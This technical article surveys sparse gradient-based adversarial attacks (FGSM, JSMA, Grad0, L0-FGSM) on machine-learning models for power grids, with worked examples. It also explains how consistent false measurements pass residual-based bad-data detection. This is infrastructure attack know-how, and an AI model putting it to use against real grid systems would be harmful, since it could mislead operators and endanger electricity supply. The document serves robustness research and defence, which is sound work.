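# L0-FGSM and sparse white-box attacks on power grid models

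## Grid models, their inputs and how a change is measured

L0-FGSM tests how easily small changes to the data can mislead a machine-learning model. It finds the k inputs to which the model's error is most sensitive and shifts only those, each by ε, in the direction that increases the error. It is a sparse version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every input by ε in a single step.

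Computer-vision researchers developed the parent method for image classifiers. Its history in power engineering starts with *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, in which Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) asked whether models proposed for the electricity grid are also vulnerable to such attacks. Some of these models have come close to use in control rooms. In their survey *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) mention iTesla, a European project that built a toolbox based on decision trees to assess the security of the continental transmission system. Gradient attacks do not apply directly to decision trees, which have no useful gradient. They apply to neural networks and other differentiable models, which in the attack literature are mostly trained by the researchers themselves.

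### What the models receive and what depends on them

The grid models are either classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed set (such as "stable" or "unstable"), or regressors, which return a number (such as tomorrow's load in megawatts). The table lists the main tasks. A bus is a node of the network where lines, generators and loads meet, and an injection is the net power that enters the network at a bus.

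| Model | Inputs | What depends on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Power quality classifier | Samples of a voltage waveform | Whether anyone acts on a disturbance that could damage equipment |
| Grid event classifier | Voltage, sometimes current and power, at several buses | Remedial action and preventive maintenance |
| Stability or security classifier | Generator output, loads, bus voltages and line flows, or the voltage trace after a fault | Whether the operator takes preventive action |
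| False data detector | Line flows and injections | Whether the control centre trusts its measurements |
| Load forecaster | Past load, temperature, building occupancy | Generation schedules and reserves |
| Renewable forecaster | Weather data | The balance of supply and demand |
| Neural state estimator | Line flows, past voltages | Choice of the cheapest generators to run; checks on what would happen if a component failed |
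| Power flow model | Generation and load across the network | Generator settings and checks against line and voltage limits |

The models differ in the number and kind of inputs they take. The event classifier in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) takes 680 voltage samples from each of three buses, or 2,040 numbers in total, all scaled to between 0 and 1. The load forecaster of Chen and colleagues, for a simulated twelve-storey office building with 16 zones, takes the last two hours of temperatures, temperature setpoints and occupancy, sampled every ten minutes.

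A classifier's mistakes are easy to count, but some do more harm than others. If a security classifier labels an unstable grid stable, the operator skips the preventive step, which Zhang and colleagues say could lead to cascading failure and widespread blackout. If it labels a stable grid unstable, the operator spends money and may cut off customers unnecessarily. A regressor's errors vary in size, and most papers report them as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the absolute error of each forecast divided by the true value, averaged over all forecasts. MAPE ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low, so two attacks with the same MAPE may do very different harm. For electricity prices, a task force of the IEEE's power engineering society (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) points out in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet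 Systems* that a forecast that misses a shortage can leave the system with too little reserve, whereas one that overstates an ordinary price mainly causes waste.

### The attacker's problem and four ways to measure a change

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles a genuine one but changes the model's output in the attacker's favour. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), files such attacks under "evasion": the model has finished training, and only the data it receives at the time of use change. (Tampering with the training data is a separate subject, poisoning.)

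Write x for the true input, y for the correct answer, f for the trained model and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. For a classifier L is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability; for a regressor it is usually the squared error. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ B,

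where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change and B is the budget. Chen and colleagues point out how closely this mirrors training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small; the attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the data to make it large. Both use the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each quantity changes, and any software that can train a neural network can also compute the attacker's version.

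The second form of the problem is to find the smallest δ that changes the model's answer. The size of this δ measures how robust the model is at that input. Both forms are hard to solve exactly for a neural network, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the inputs with many local peaks.

Everything then hangs on what "size" means. Four measures are in common use. Take six readings, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that an attack changes them by

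δ = (0, 0.03, 0, −0.04, 0, 0).

- L0 counts the readings that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.04.

A second attack moves all six readings by 0.02, some up and some down. Its L0 is 6 and its L1 is 0.12, both larger than for the first attack. Its L2 is 0.049, almost the same, and its L∞ is 0.02, half as large. Which attack is smaller therefore depends on the measure.

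Tripling every entry of δ triples the other three measures but leaves L0 at 2, so L0 is strictly a count and not a norm, though the literature calls it one. A limit on L0 alone restricts the attacker very little, since the two permitted readings could still move as far as the scale allows. L0-FGSM therefore has two budgets, the number of readings changed, k, and the size of each change, ε. Its perturbation has an L0 of k, an L1 of kε, an L2 of ε√k and an L∞ of ε.

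For an input of 2,040 samples, with ε at 0.03 and k at 204, plain FGSM produces a change with an L1 norm of 61.2 and an L2 norm of about 1.36. L0-FGSM produces a change with norms of 6.1 and 0.43. Here k is 10% of the inputs, and some papers state it as that share and write it γ. Both changes have the same L∞ norm, 0.03, so the value of ε alone does not show whether an attack is sparse or dense.

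The same ε also corresponds to different physical changes in different inputs, because it is measured on the scaled data that the model receives. A scaled change of 0.04 is 8 MW on a line whose flow ranges over 200 MW, but 0.4% of nominal voltage at a bus whose voltage stays between 95% and 105% of nominal.

Grid researchers have not settled on one way to measure a change. Zhang and colleagues found in their survey that L2 and L∞ are widely used. One study of state estimation used L∞ because voltages and angles vary within a narrow range. Another measured the robustness of a stability model under L1, L2 and L∞ and got a different result for each, with no reason to prefer any of them.

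### Who knows the gradient

L0-FGSM uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, which requires access to the model's internals. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. NIST defines the term broadly to cover full knowledge of the training data, architecture and training settings, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge and "black-box" for little or none.

One option for an attacker without the model's parameters is to train a surrogate model on similar data, compute the perturbation on it, and rely on the target making the same mistake. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. NIST cites work that attributes the success of such transfers to the vulnerability of the target and the complexity of the surrogate. A sparse attack requires a closer match between surrogate and target than a dense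 one. FGSM needs only the sign of each gradient entry to agree with the target's, while L0-FGSM also needs the ranking of the entries to agree, or it will use its k changes on inputs that have little effect on the target.

The other substitute is to query the target model. If the model returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change when the input changes slightly. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the boundary between classes. Both methods require repeated access to the running model, which is a strong assumption for a system inside a utility.

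Grid researchers disagree about how much black-box attacks matter. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025), which studies models that predict whether voltage will recover after a fault, treats these attacks as generally weaker but closer to what a real system would face. *QSTAformer* (2025), which studies the same task, leaves them out because of their "limited threat level in power systems". NIST calls them the most practical attacks. These positions can be reconciled, since black-box attacks are the attacks most likely to be available to an outsider but also the most likely to fail.

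Defenders test models against white-box attacks even though, according to Zhang and colleagues, model weights are often secret and a white-box attacker would usually have to be a malicious insider. They do so to cover the worst case. Secrecy can fail, and a model that withstands the best attack available to someone who knows everything about it will also withstand someone who knows less and has the same budget. Even with full knowledge of the model, L0-FGSM may not find that best attack, because its single gradient step treats the model as linear, which a neural network is not. A successful white-box L0-FGSM attack shows that the model has a weakness, but after a failed one, a more careful search might still succeed.

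### State estimation and bad data detection

Most grid measurements pass through state estimation before they reach a model. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe state estimation as finding the best estimate of the grid's state from meter readings and a model of the network. The state is the set of voltage magnitudes and angles at all buses. One angle serves as the reference, so a network of N buses has 2N − 1 unknowns, which is 27 for a 14-bus network. The control centre can calculate every flow in the network from these values. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) lists economic dispatch and contingency analysis among the tasks that rely on the state estimate.

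The method works because there are more readings than unknowns. The estimator searches for the state whose predicted readings are closest to the actual ones. It squares each meter's residual (the difference between the actual and predicted readings), divides by the variance of that meter's error so that accurate meters count for more, and minimises the sum. The full version uses the nonlinear equations of alternating current, but many papers use a linear approximation called the DC model. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes this model as having only voltage angles as unknowns and only active power flows and injections as readings.

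Bad data detection uses the residuals, which are the differences between the meter readings and the values computed from the estimated state. If the readings agree with one another, some state fits them all and the residuals are small. If one meter is badly off, no state fits them all, and the weighted sum of squared residuals exceeds a threshold. If the errors are random and normally distributed, as is usually assumed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. As *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) explains, the operator picks a tolerable false alarm rate and reads the threshold from that distribution.

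In a toy case, three meters on the same line, each with a typical error of 1 MW, read 100, 101 and 99 MW. The best estimate is 100 MW and the squared residuals add up to 2. With three readings and one unknown, there are two degrees of freedom, and a 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 5.99, so the readings pass. If the third meter reads 105 instead, the estimate moves to 102, the residuals are −2, −1 and 3, and the sum of their squares is 14, which raises an alarm. Adding 6 MW to all three original readings leaves the sum at 2, so they pass even though the estimate is wrong by 6 MW. The test checks whether the readings are consistent, so it passes false readings that are consistent with each other. False data injection, the falsification of measurements to give the operator a wrong picture of the grid, is based on this idea.

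Not every control centre sums the residuals. The variant in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) scales each residual by its expected spread and compares only the largest with the threshold. Neither version checks data that never enter the estimator, such as weather feeds and building occupancy counts, which are not part of the network equations. A load forecaster that relies on such data needs another check.

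### Why a grid reading is not a pixel

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a red traffic light, 2,000 by 1,000 pixels, that a classifier labels as green after one pixel in a corner turns green. The L0 of that change is 1, out of two million pixels. The pixel's value changed a lot, but green is a valid value for a pixel, and no physical law ties its colour to that of its neighbours.

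A grid reading has a unit and a physical range, and the network equations tie it to other readings. If two lines bring 60 MW and 40 MW to a bus with a single load, the load meter should show about 100 MW. If that reading alone is raised to 120 MW, the three readings are inconsistent, whether or not a machine-learning model detects it. Zografopoulos and colleagues therefore conclude that measurements altered to attack a false data detector must both mislead the model and obey the physics of the network. Zhang and colleagues doubt on the same grounds that L0 suits power data at all, since a limit on the number of changes allows a large error in any one reading. The ε in L0-FGSM only partly answers this objection, because even a small change can break the balance between readings.

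Grid data differs from images in three other ways that make it harder to attack or compare. The normal range of a reading shifts with the season and the operating schedule, while a pixel value always lies between 0 and 255. Anyone can view an image, but a grid model's inputs come from meters spread over a large area, and even the list of inputs may be confidential. Finally, a wrong label hardly counts as an attack unless someone acts on it and this affects grid operations.

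The survey adds that power data change slowly because heavy machines have inertia, so a sudden jump looks suspicious. This is true of load and generation readings taken every few minutes, but not of the waveforms given to a power quality classifier, which is meant to recognise abrupt impulses among other disturbances. A voltage waveform is the grid input most like an image because it consists of hundreds of samples of one quantity, in one unit and on one scale. A vector of line flows and injections is the least like an image, and results from waveform models need to be tested again before they are applied to models that use such vectors.

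## From changing every input to changing a few, 2014 to 2017

FGSM began as a test of a theory about image classifiers. By 2014 researchers knew that changes too small for a person to see could make a network misclassify an image, but they found these changes with a slow numerical search that had to be run again for each image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, while a common guess was that their extreme nonlinearity was the cause. If the paper's explanation is right, a single step computed from a linear approximation should be enough to fool a network.

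Their argument starts with a linear score, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Raising each input by ε if its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative, increases the score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though each input still changes by only ε. With 2,040 voltage samples, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and an ε of 0.03, the score rises by about 3, although no sample moves by more than 3% of its range.

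### The step that changes every input

For a model that is not linear, the attacker replaces the loss with its first-order expansion around the true input x, which keeps only the slope. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. No term depends on any other, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best step and its predicted gain are therefore

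δ = ε·sign(g), gain = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

This method, FGSM, uses only the sign of each slope, so an input with a steep slope moves as far as one with a shallow slope. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the step is exactly optimal because the loss depends on the inputs only through the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. They argue that a change this large is acceptable because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. At the same ε, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Another network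 misclassified 87.15% of small colour photographs altered with ε = 0.1. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because on average it does not align with the gradient, so most of its effects cancel out.

These results show that the step works, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, but their slope can change at each border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many such regions, and tends to cross more than a line in a random direction does. The network is therefore not linear over the whole step. FGSM presumably still works because the slope keeps roughly the same direction across many borders, but the predicted gain is only an estimate.

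### Keeping only k inputs

Now suppose that the attacker may change at most k inputs. Once the attacker has chosen a set of k, the same argument applies within it: each chosen input should move by ε·sign(gᵢ), and the predicted gain is ε times the sum of |gᵢ| over the set. That leaves the choice of the set. If it omits an input with a steeper slope than one it contains, swapping the two raises the gain, so the set was not the best. The best set must consist of the k inputs with the largest |gᵢ|, which gives L0-FGSM:

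δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) if |gᵢ| is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise.

Without the second budget, ε, the linear problem has no maximum, because the attacker could move a single input with a nonzero slope by any amount t, for a predicted gain of t|gᵢ|. Image researchers often use the pixel scale to limit the size of each change. For example, the attack in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) caps the number of changed pixels and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) states explicit L0 and L∞ limits.

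Limiting the attacker to k inputs reduces how much the attack can raise a score. Suppose a linear score has six inputs with weights (4, −3, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), and ε is 0.2. The gradient is the list of weights. With k = 2, the attacker changes the first two inputs because their weights are largest in absolute value. The step is (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the score rises by 0.2 × (4 + 3) = 1.4. FGSM changes all six inputs and raises the score by 0.2 × 11 = 2.2.

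| Inputs changed (k) | Gain | Share of FGSM's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 91% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 95% |
| 6 | 2.2 | 100% |

Changing the first two of the six inputs produces almost two thirds of FGSM's gain because the weights are uneven. If all six weights had the same magnitude, changing two inputs would produce exactly one third. Changing the last two inputs instead would gain only 0.2. To match FGSM's gain of 2.2 by changing only the first two, the attacker would have to raise ε to about 0.31.

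The gap between sparse and dense attacks can be much wider with more inputs, since the gain from FGSM grows with the total number of inputs, n, and the gain from L0-FGSM grows only with the number changed, k. In an image of 784 pixels with equal slopes, an attacker who changes 32 pixels needs an ε 24.5 times as large to match FGSM. A sparse attack therefore needs either a gradient concentrated on a few inputs or large changes to each input it alters.

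Ranking inputs by slope is easy only because the linear approximation lets every input contribute separately. In a real network the effect of one change depends on the others, and there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels out of 784. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) points out that finding the smallest number of changes that fools a network is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The k steepest inputs are a good guess at the best set, but they are not guaranteed to be the best. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that one-step L0 attacks choose locations poorly enough to spoil the training of networks meant to resist such attacks.

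Even so, ranking by gradients does much better than chance. In *LP-BFGS attack*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) applied FGSM to a limited number of the 196,608 pixel values in each photograph. They ranked the values by integrated gradients, a score that accumulates the slope along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. The table gives the percentage of images for which the attack changed the network's answer.

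| Values changed | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.6% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 400 | 44.2% | 24.5% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 59.0% | 39.3% | 21.9% |

The choice of inputs matters most when the attacker can change very few. Changing the 40 highest-ranked values succeeds more than twice as often as changing 40 random ones, but with 1,000 values it succeeds only one and a half times as often. These results come from ranking inputs by integrated gradients, so they support L0-FGSM's ranking by local slope only indirectly. The changes were also as large as the pixel scale allowed, much larger than the small ε of ordinary FGSM.

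### The saliency map attack

A year after FGSM, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presented an attack that changes only a few inputs. The researchers thought it would help with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images, but they tested it on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" begins with a toy network with two inputs, trained to compute the logical AND. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95. Near (1, 0), a change of that size would do little because the slope is almost flat. An attacker who knows where the slope is steep can therefore change the output a lot by changing one input slightly.

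In the full method, usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), the attacker first picks a target, which is the wrong class the network should output. The method then repeats four steps.

1. Compute the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every class's output with respect to every input. For ten digits and 784 pixels it has 7,840 entries, whereas FGSM uses only the 784 slopes of the loss.
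2. For each pixel, take α, the slope of the target class's output, and β, the sum of the slopes for all the other classes. Raising the pixel helps if α is positive and β is negative. Its saliency is then α × |β|, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Raise the most salient pixels by a fixed amount θ.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has reached the end of its range. Stop if the network now chooses the target class, if no pixels are left, or if the attacker has used up the permitted number of changes.

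In practice Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs, because very few single pixels pass the test in the second step. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first fails alone because it slightly helps the other classes, and the second because it slightly hurts the target. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9 and score highly. Scoring pairs meant searching 306,936 of them in the first round, but each altered image still took less than a second to produce.

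With θ set to 1, the attack raised every altered pixel to the top of its range. Smaller values of θ required changing more pixels. The attack was tried on 30,000 images with each of the nine wrong digits as a target, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded within a limit of 14.5% of the pixels. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The digits that the network classified most confidently required the most changes.

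Lowering pixel values instead of raising them worked only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues suggest that lowering them removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. It probably also mattered that most pixels in these images are background and already at 0, so they cannot go lower.

Volunteers still named about 90% of the digits correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for the originals. But adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels revealed the attack, because the total was always larger for the altered images than for the originals. Papernot and colleagues caution that this check may not work on other kinds of data.

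The main difference between JSMA and L0-FGSM is that JSMA recomputes the slopes after every pair of changes, which makes better use of each change. Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on small colour photographs, with a limit of 100 changed pixel values. One-step FGSM on the highest-ranked values fooled the network in 48.9% of cases. JSMA succeeded in 85.8% of cases, with 47 changes on average, even though it had to reach a randomly chosen target class, which is harder. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) later added a variant that needs no target.

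### Grad0 and the room left to move

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, returned to FGSM's single gradient and added an L0 limit, calling the result Grad0. Yize Chen, the second author, led the 2018 study that applied the idea to power systems. Grad0 assumes inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss.
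2. For each input, find the end of the range that raises the loss: 1 if the slope is positive, 0 if it is not.
3. Multiply each slope by the distance from the input's present value to that end.
4. Move the k inputs with the largest products all the way to the end of their range and leave the rest alone.
5. Check whether the model's label has changed. If not, the attack has failed.

The third step follows from the same expansion as FGSM. Here the limit on each change is no longer ε but the room the input has left, rᵢ, so the most an input can contribute is |gᵢ|rᵢ. An input already at its limit contributes nothing, however steep its slope. Suppose the six inputs of the earlier example have these values:

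| Input | Slope | Value | Room | Magnitude of slope × room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With k = 2, Grad0 changes inputs 2 and 3 and gains 2.9. An attacker who ranked inputs by slope alone would choose inputs 1 and 2 and gain only 1.5, because input 1 cannot rise.

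The same correction applies to L0-FGSM whenever inputs have a fixed range. Each input can then move by ε or by the room it has left, whichever is smaller, and the best ranking multiplies |gᵢ| by that distance. If every input has at least ε of room, this is the same as ranking by slope alone. In the example, with ε = 0.2, ranking by slope gains 0.6 and the corrected ranking gains 1.0. Plain FGSM doesn't need a ranking because it changes every input. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, describes an option that clips FGSM's output to the valid range. When clipping cancels the change to one input, FGSM loses one contribution among hundreds, while L0-FGSM loses one of its k changes.

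Hosseini and colleagues also describe a greedy version, MG, which changes the single best input, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the label changes. This helps when inputs carry overlapping information. Take a loss of 5 × min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 3x₃, with the inputs at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The slopes are 5, 5 and 3, and multiplying each by how far its input can rise before reaching 1 gives 3, 3 and 2.4. With k = 2, Grad0 raises the first two inputs to 1 for a predicted gain of 6, but raising their sum above 1 adds nothing to the loss, so the actual gain is 1. MG raises the first input, which reduces the second's slope to zero, and then raises the third, for a total gain of 3.4. MG needs one gradient computation for each changed input, while Grad0 needs only one in total.

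The experiments tested whether these attacks work on models whose gradients are unknown. In the strictest setting, the attacker had 100 labelled digits for training a surrogate, another 50 for checking it, and no access to the target model. A greedy attack aimed at a chosen wrong class transferred to the target 66% of the time when it changed 10% of the pixels, and 78% of the time when it changed 20%. For attacks that accept any wrong class, Hosseini and colleagues report that Grad0 and FGSM performed similarly. The sparse attack also needs to rank the inputs correctly, but this evidently made little difference on simple images with a large k. Both kinds of attack also transferred to classifiers that the researchers had trained on Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services, though the rate on traffic signs was fairly low for Amazon's.

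MG was originally meant for defense. The researchers added a "null" label to the classifier for inputs that look tampered with, and used MG to decide how much probability that label should get. For example, if MG could fool the classifier on 30% of images with a given number of changes, they gave training images with that many changes a null probability of 30%. After this training, no transferred attack succeeded on the digits. On the traffic signs, the success rate was close to zero for sparse attacks and below 10% for dense ones. This difference is unsurprising, since the classifier had trained on sparse changes.

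### Where the name comes from

No published paper appears to define an attack called "L0-FGSM". The label is best read as a name for a family of attacks that compute a gradient, select a limited number of inputs and change those in one step. Grad0 is the earliest close match, and Hosseini and colleagues describe it as FGSM adapted to an L0 limit.

Other authors use other names or none. Chen and colleagues cite Grad0 for the case with an L0 limit and FGSM for the case with an L∞ limit, but don't name their own sparse version. Zhang, Qian and colleagues call the attack restricted to k pixel values "FGSM", and Zhong and colleagues use the term "1-step attacks". The names may vary partly because the field is small. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) describe L0 attacks as the least studied kind, since the limit on the number of changes is hard to handle with gradient methods. Much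 of the later work is on iterative attacks, and *Sparse-PGD* (2024) notes that multi-step variants of FGSM significantly outperform the original.

The published forms differ in ways that affect their results:

| Form | How it ranks the inputs | How far it moves them |
|---|---|---|
| L0-FGSM | Magnitude of the slope | ε |
| Grad0 | Slope × available room | To the end of the range |
| Chen and colleagues | Size of the gradient entry | ε × slope |
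| Zhang, Qian and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Up to 1, within the pixel range |

Chen and colleagues' version drops the sign function and multiplies ε by the gradient itself. An input with a slope of 4 then changes eight times as much as one with a slope of 0.5, and ε no longer gives the size of any change. The FGSM formula in the CleverHans report also lacks the sign function, so the omission is not limited to power engineering. Two papers that report the same k and ε may therefore describe quite different changes to the data.

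## The first sparse gradient attacks on grid models, 2018

Much of the early research on false data in power systems concerned state estimation, where an attacker has to get past the residual test. Chen, Tan and Deka turned to learned models that use grid data in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, presented at an IEEE smart grid conference in 2018. Zhang and colleagues credit them as the first to raise the question of adversarial examples for power quality classification and building energy forecasts. The paper contains one sparse attack and two experiments, one on a classifier and one on a forecaster.

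### One attack for labels and forecasts

As usual, the attacker maximises the loss while keeping the size of the changes to the inputs within a budget B. An index d selects how that size is measured. Setting d = ∞ leads to FGSM. Chen, Tan and Deka set d = 0, so B limits the number of altered inputs, and they state it as a share γ of all inputs. A second parameter, ε, scales the changes. The algorithm has four steps.

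1. Train a surrogate model, because the attacker does not have the target's parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the true input.
3. Select the largest entries of the gradient, up to the share γ.
4. Add ε times the gradient to the selected inputs and leave the others alone.

Grad0, which Chen had helped to develop a year earlier, moves each chosen input to the end of its range and checks whether the label has changed. A forecast has no label to check, and a room temperature at the end of its range would look odd. The paper's main addition to the method is to replace the full range with ε and allow any differentiable loss, so that the same four steps work whether the model outputs a label or a number.

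### Voltage signals

Chen, Tan and Deka simulated 200 voltage signals of each of four kinds and trained a three-layer neural network to classify them. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on clean data, but accuracy fell to 67.5% when the attack changed 40% of the entries with ε = 0.1.

The drop is too large to be chance. Even on a test set of only 40 signals, it would mean 27 correct answers instead of 39. But the network still did much better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four equally common kinds of signal. The 40% limit is also generous for an attack that is supposed to be sparse, since it would allow changes to 200 samples in a waveform of 500.

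The paper's introduction says the attack causes over 70% misclassification, but an accuracy of 67.5% means that the network mislabeled only 32.5% of the signals. At 70% misclassification, its accuracy would be close to chance. Perhaps the higher figure refers to a stronger setting, with a larger γ or ε, or perhaps someone confused accuracy with error. The 67.5% figure is safer to cite because it is reported with its settings.

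### The load of an office building

The second model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one time step at a time and carries information from each step to the next. It forecasts the load of the simulated office building from two hours of temperatures, setpoints and occupancy at ten-minute intervals, or 12 time steps. If each of the building's 16 zones supplies all three quantities, the input has 576 entries, and an attack with γ = 10% changes about 58 of them.

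Chen, Tan and Deka tested the network on one week of data. They used MAPE to measure both the forecast error and the deviation of the inputs from their true values.

| ε | Temperature deviation | Occupancy deviation | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 0% | 0% | 5.29% |
| 0.01 | 0.35% | 2.44% | 25.90% |
| 0.03 | 1.07% | 6.94% | 31.55% |
| 0.05 | 1.86% | 12.36% | 55.37% |

The forecast error is measured against the true load, so it includes the network's error on clean data. At ε = 0.01, the attack must have moved the forecasts by at least 20.6% of the true load on average (25.90 minus 5.29), and may have moved them by as much as 31.2%. Both figures are far larger than the average temperature change of 0.35%.

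However, if the average input deviations cover all the readings, they understate the changes to the altered ones, because the attack left 90% of the readings alone. If the changes fell evenly on all kinds of input, the altered temperatures moved by about 3.5% at ε = 0.01 and the altered occupancy figures by about 24%. At ε = 0.05, the altered occupancy figures would be off by more than 120%, which is not a subtle change. The true numbers depend on how the attack divided its changes between temperature and occupancy, which the averages do not show.

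Percentages are also an awkward measure for these inputs. A change of 1 °C in a room at 22 °C is 4.5%, but in Fahrenheit the same change is 2.5%. For occupancy, the formula divides by the true value, which is zero in an empty office at night. A few nearly empty rooms could account for much of the occupancy deviation.

The input deviations grow almost in proportion to ε, as they should after a single step, but the forecast error rises unevenly, by 20.6 points for the first 0.01, 5.7 for the next 0.02 and 23.8 for the last 0.02. The network's nonlinearity could explain this, but with data from only one building and one week, it is hard to tell whether the pattern comes from the model or from chance in the data. The results table also omits the error caused by random changes of the same size, which would be a useful comparison.

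Chen, Tan and Deka also plotted the forecasts for ε = 0.03. They describe the attacked forecast as fluctuating so much that it would be useless to the building's operators. This is a real failure of the model, but an operator would probably notice it.

### The raw gradient and its sign

The printed update omits FGSM's sign function. The paper also doesn't specify whether the "largest" entries the attacker should select are largest by absolute value or by signed value. An entry of −4 ranks above an entry of 3 only by absolute value.

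Take a gradient of (0.5, −4, 3, −1, 2), with k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The two choices give four different attacks.

| Meaning of "largest" | Step | Changes to the five inputs | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Sign | (0, −0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.7 |
| Size | Raw gradient | (0, −0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) | 2.5 |
| Signed value | Sign | (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Signed value | Raw gradient | (0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.2) | 1.3 |

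Ranking by signed value misses the second input, which has the steepest slope, because that slope is negative and the attacker would have to lower the input. If every slope were negative, this ranking would pick the inputs that matter least. The attack also loses more strength as it changes more inputs. If the slopes followed a normal distribution centred on zero, a raw-gradient step that ranked inputs by signed value would achieve about 74% of the predicted gain of one that ranked them by size at γ = 10%, and about 57% at γ = 40%. Chen, Tan and Deka presumably meant size. Grad0 avoids this ambiguity because Hosseini and colleagues rank inputs by the product of slope and available room, which is never negative.

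The missing sign is harder to dismiss as loose wording, because stepping along the raw gradient is itself a known method. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) introduced it for images as "fast gradient value" and found that its changes looked quite different from FGSM's, which covered almost the whole image, including the background. According to *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the fast gradient method uses the sign only in its L∞-limited version.

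The reason is a short piece of algebra. A cap on each change leads to the sign step, as in FGSM. With a cap ρ on the L2 length of the whole change, the attacker does best to spend more on the steeper slopes. If S is the set of the k steepest inputs, the best step and its predicted gain are

δᵢ = ρgᵢ / √(Σg²) for i in S, gain = ρ√(Σg²),

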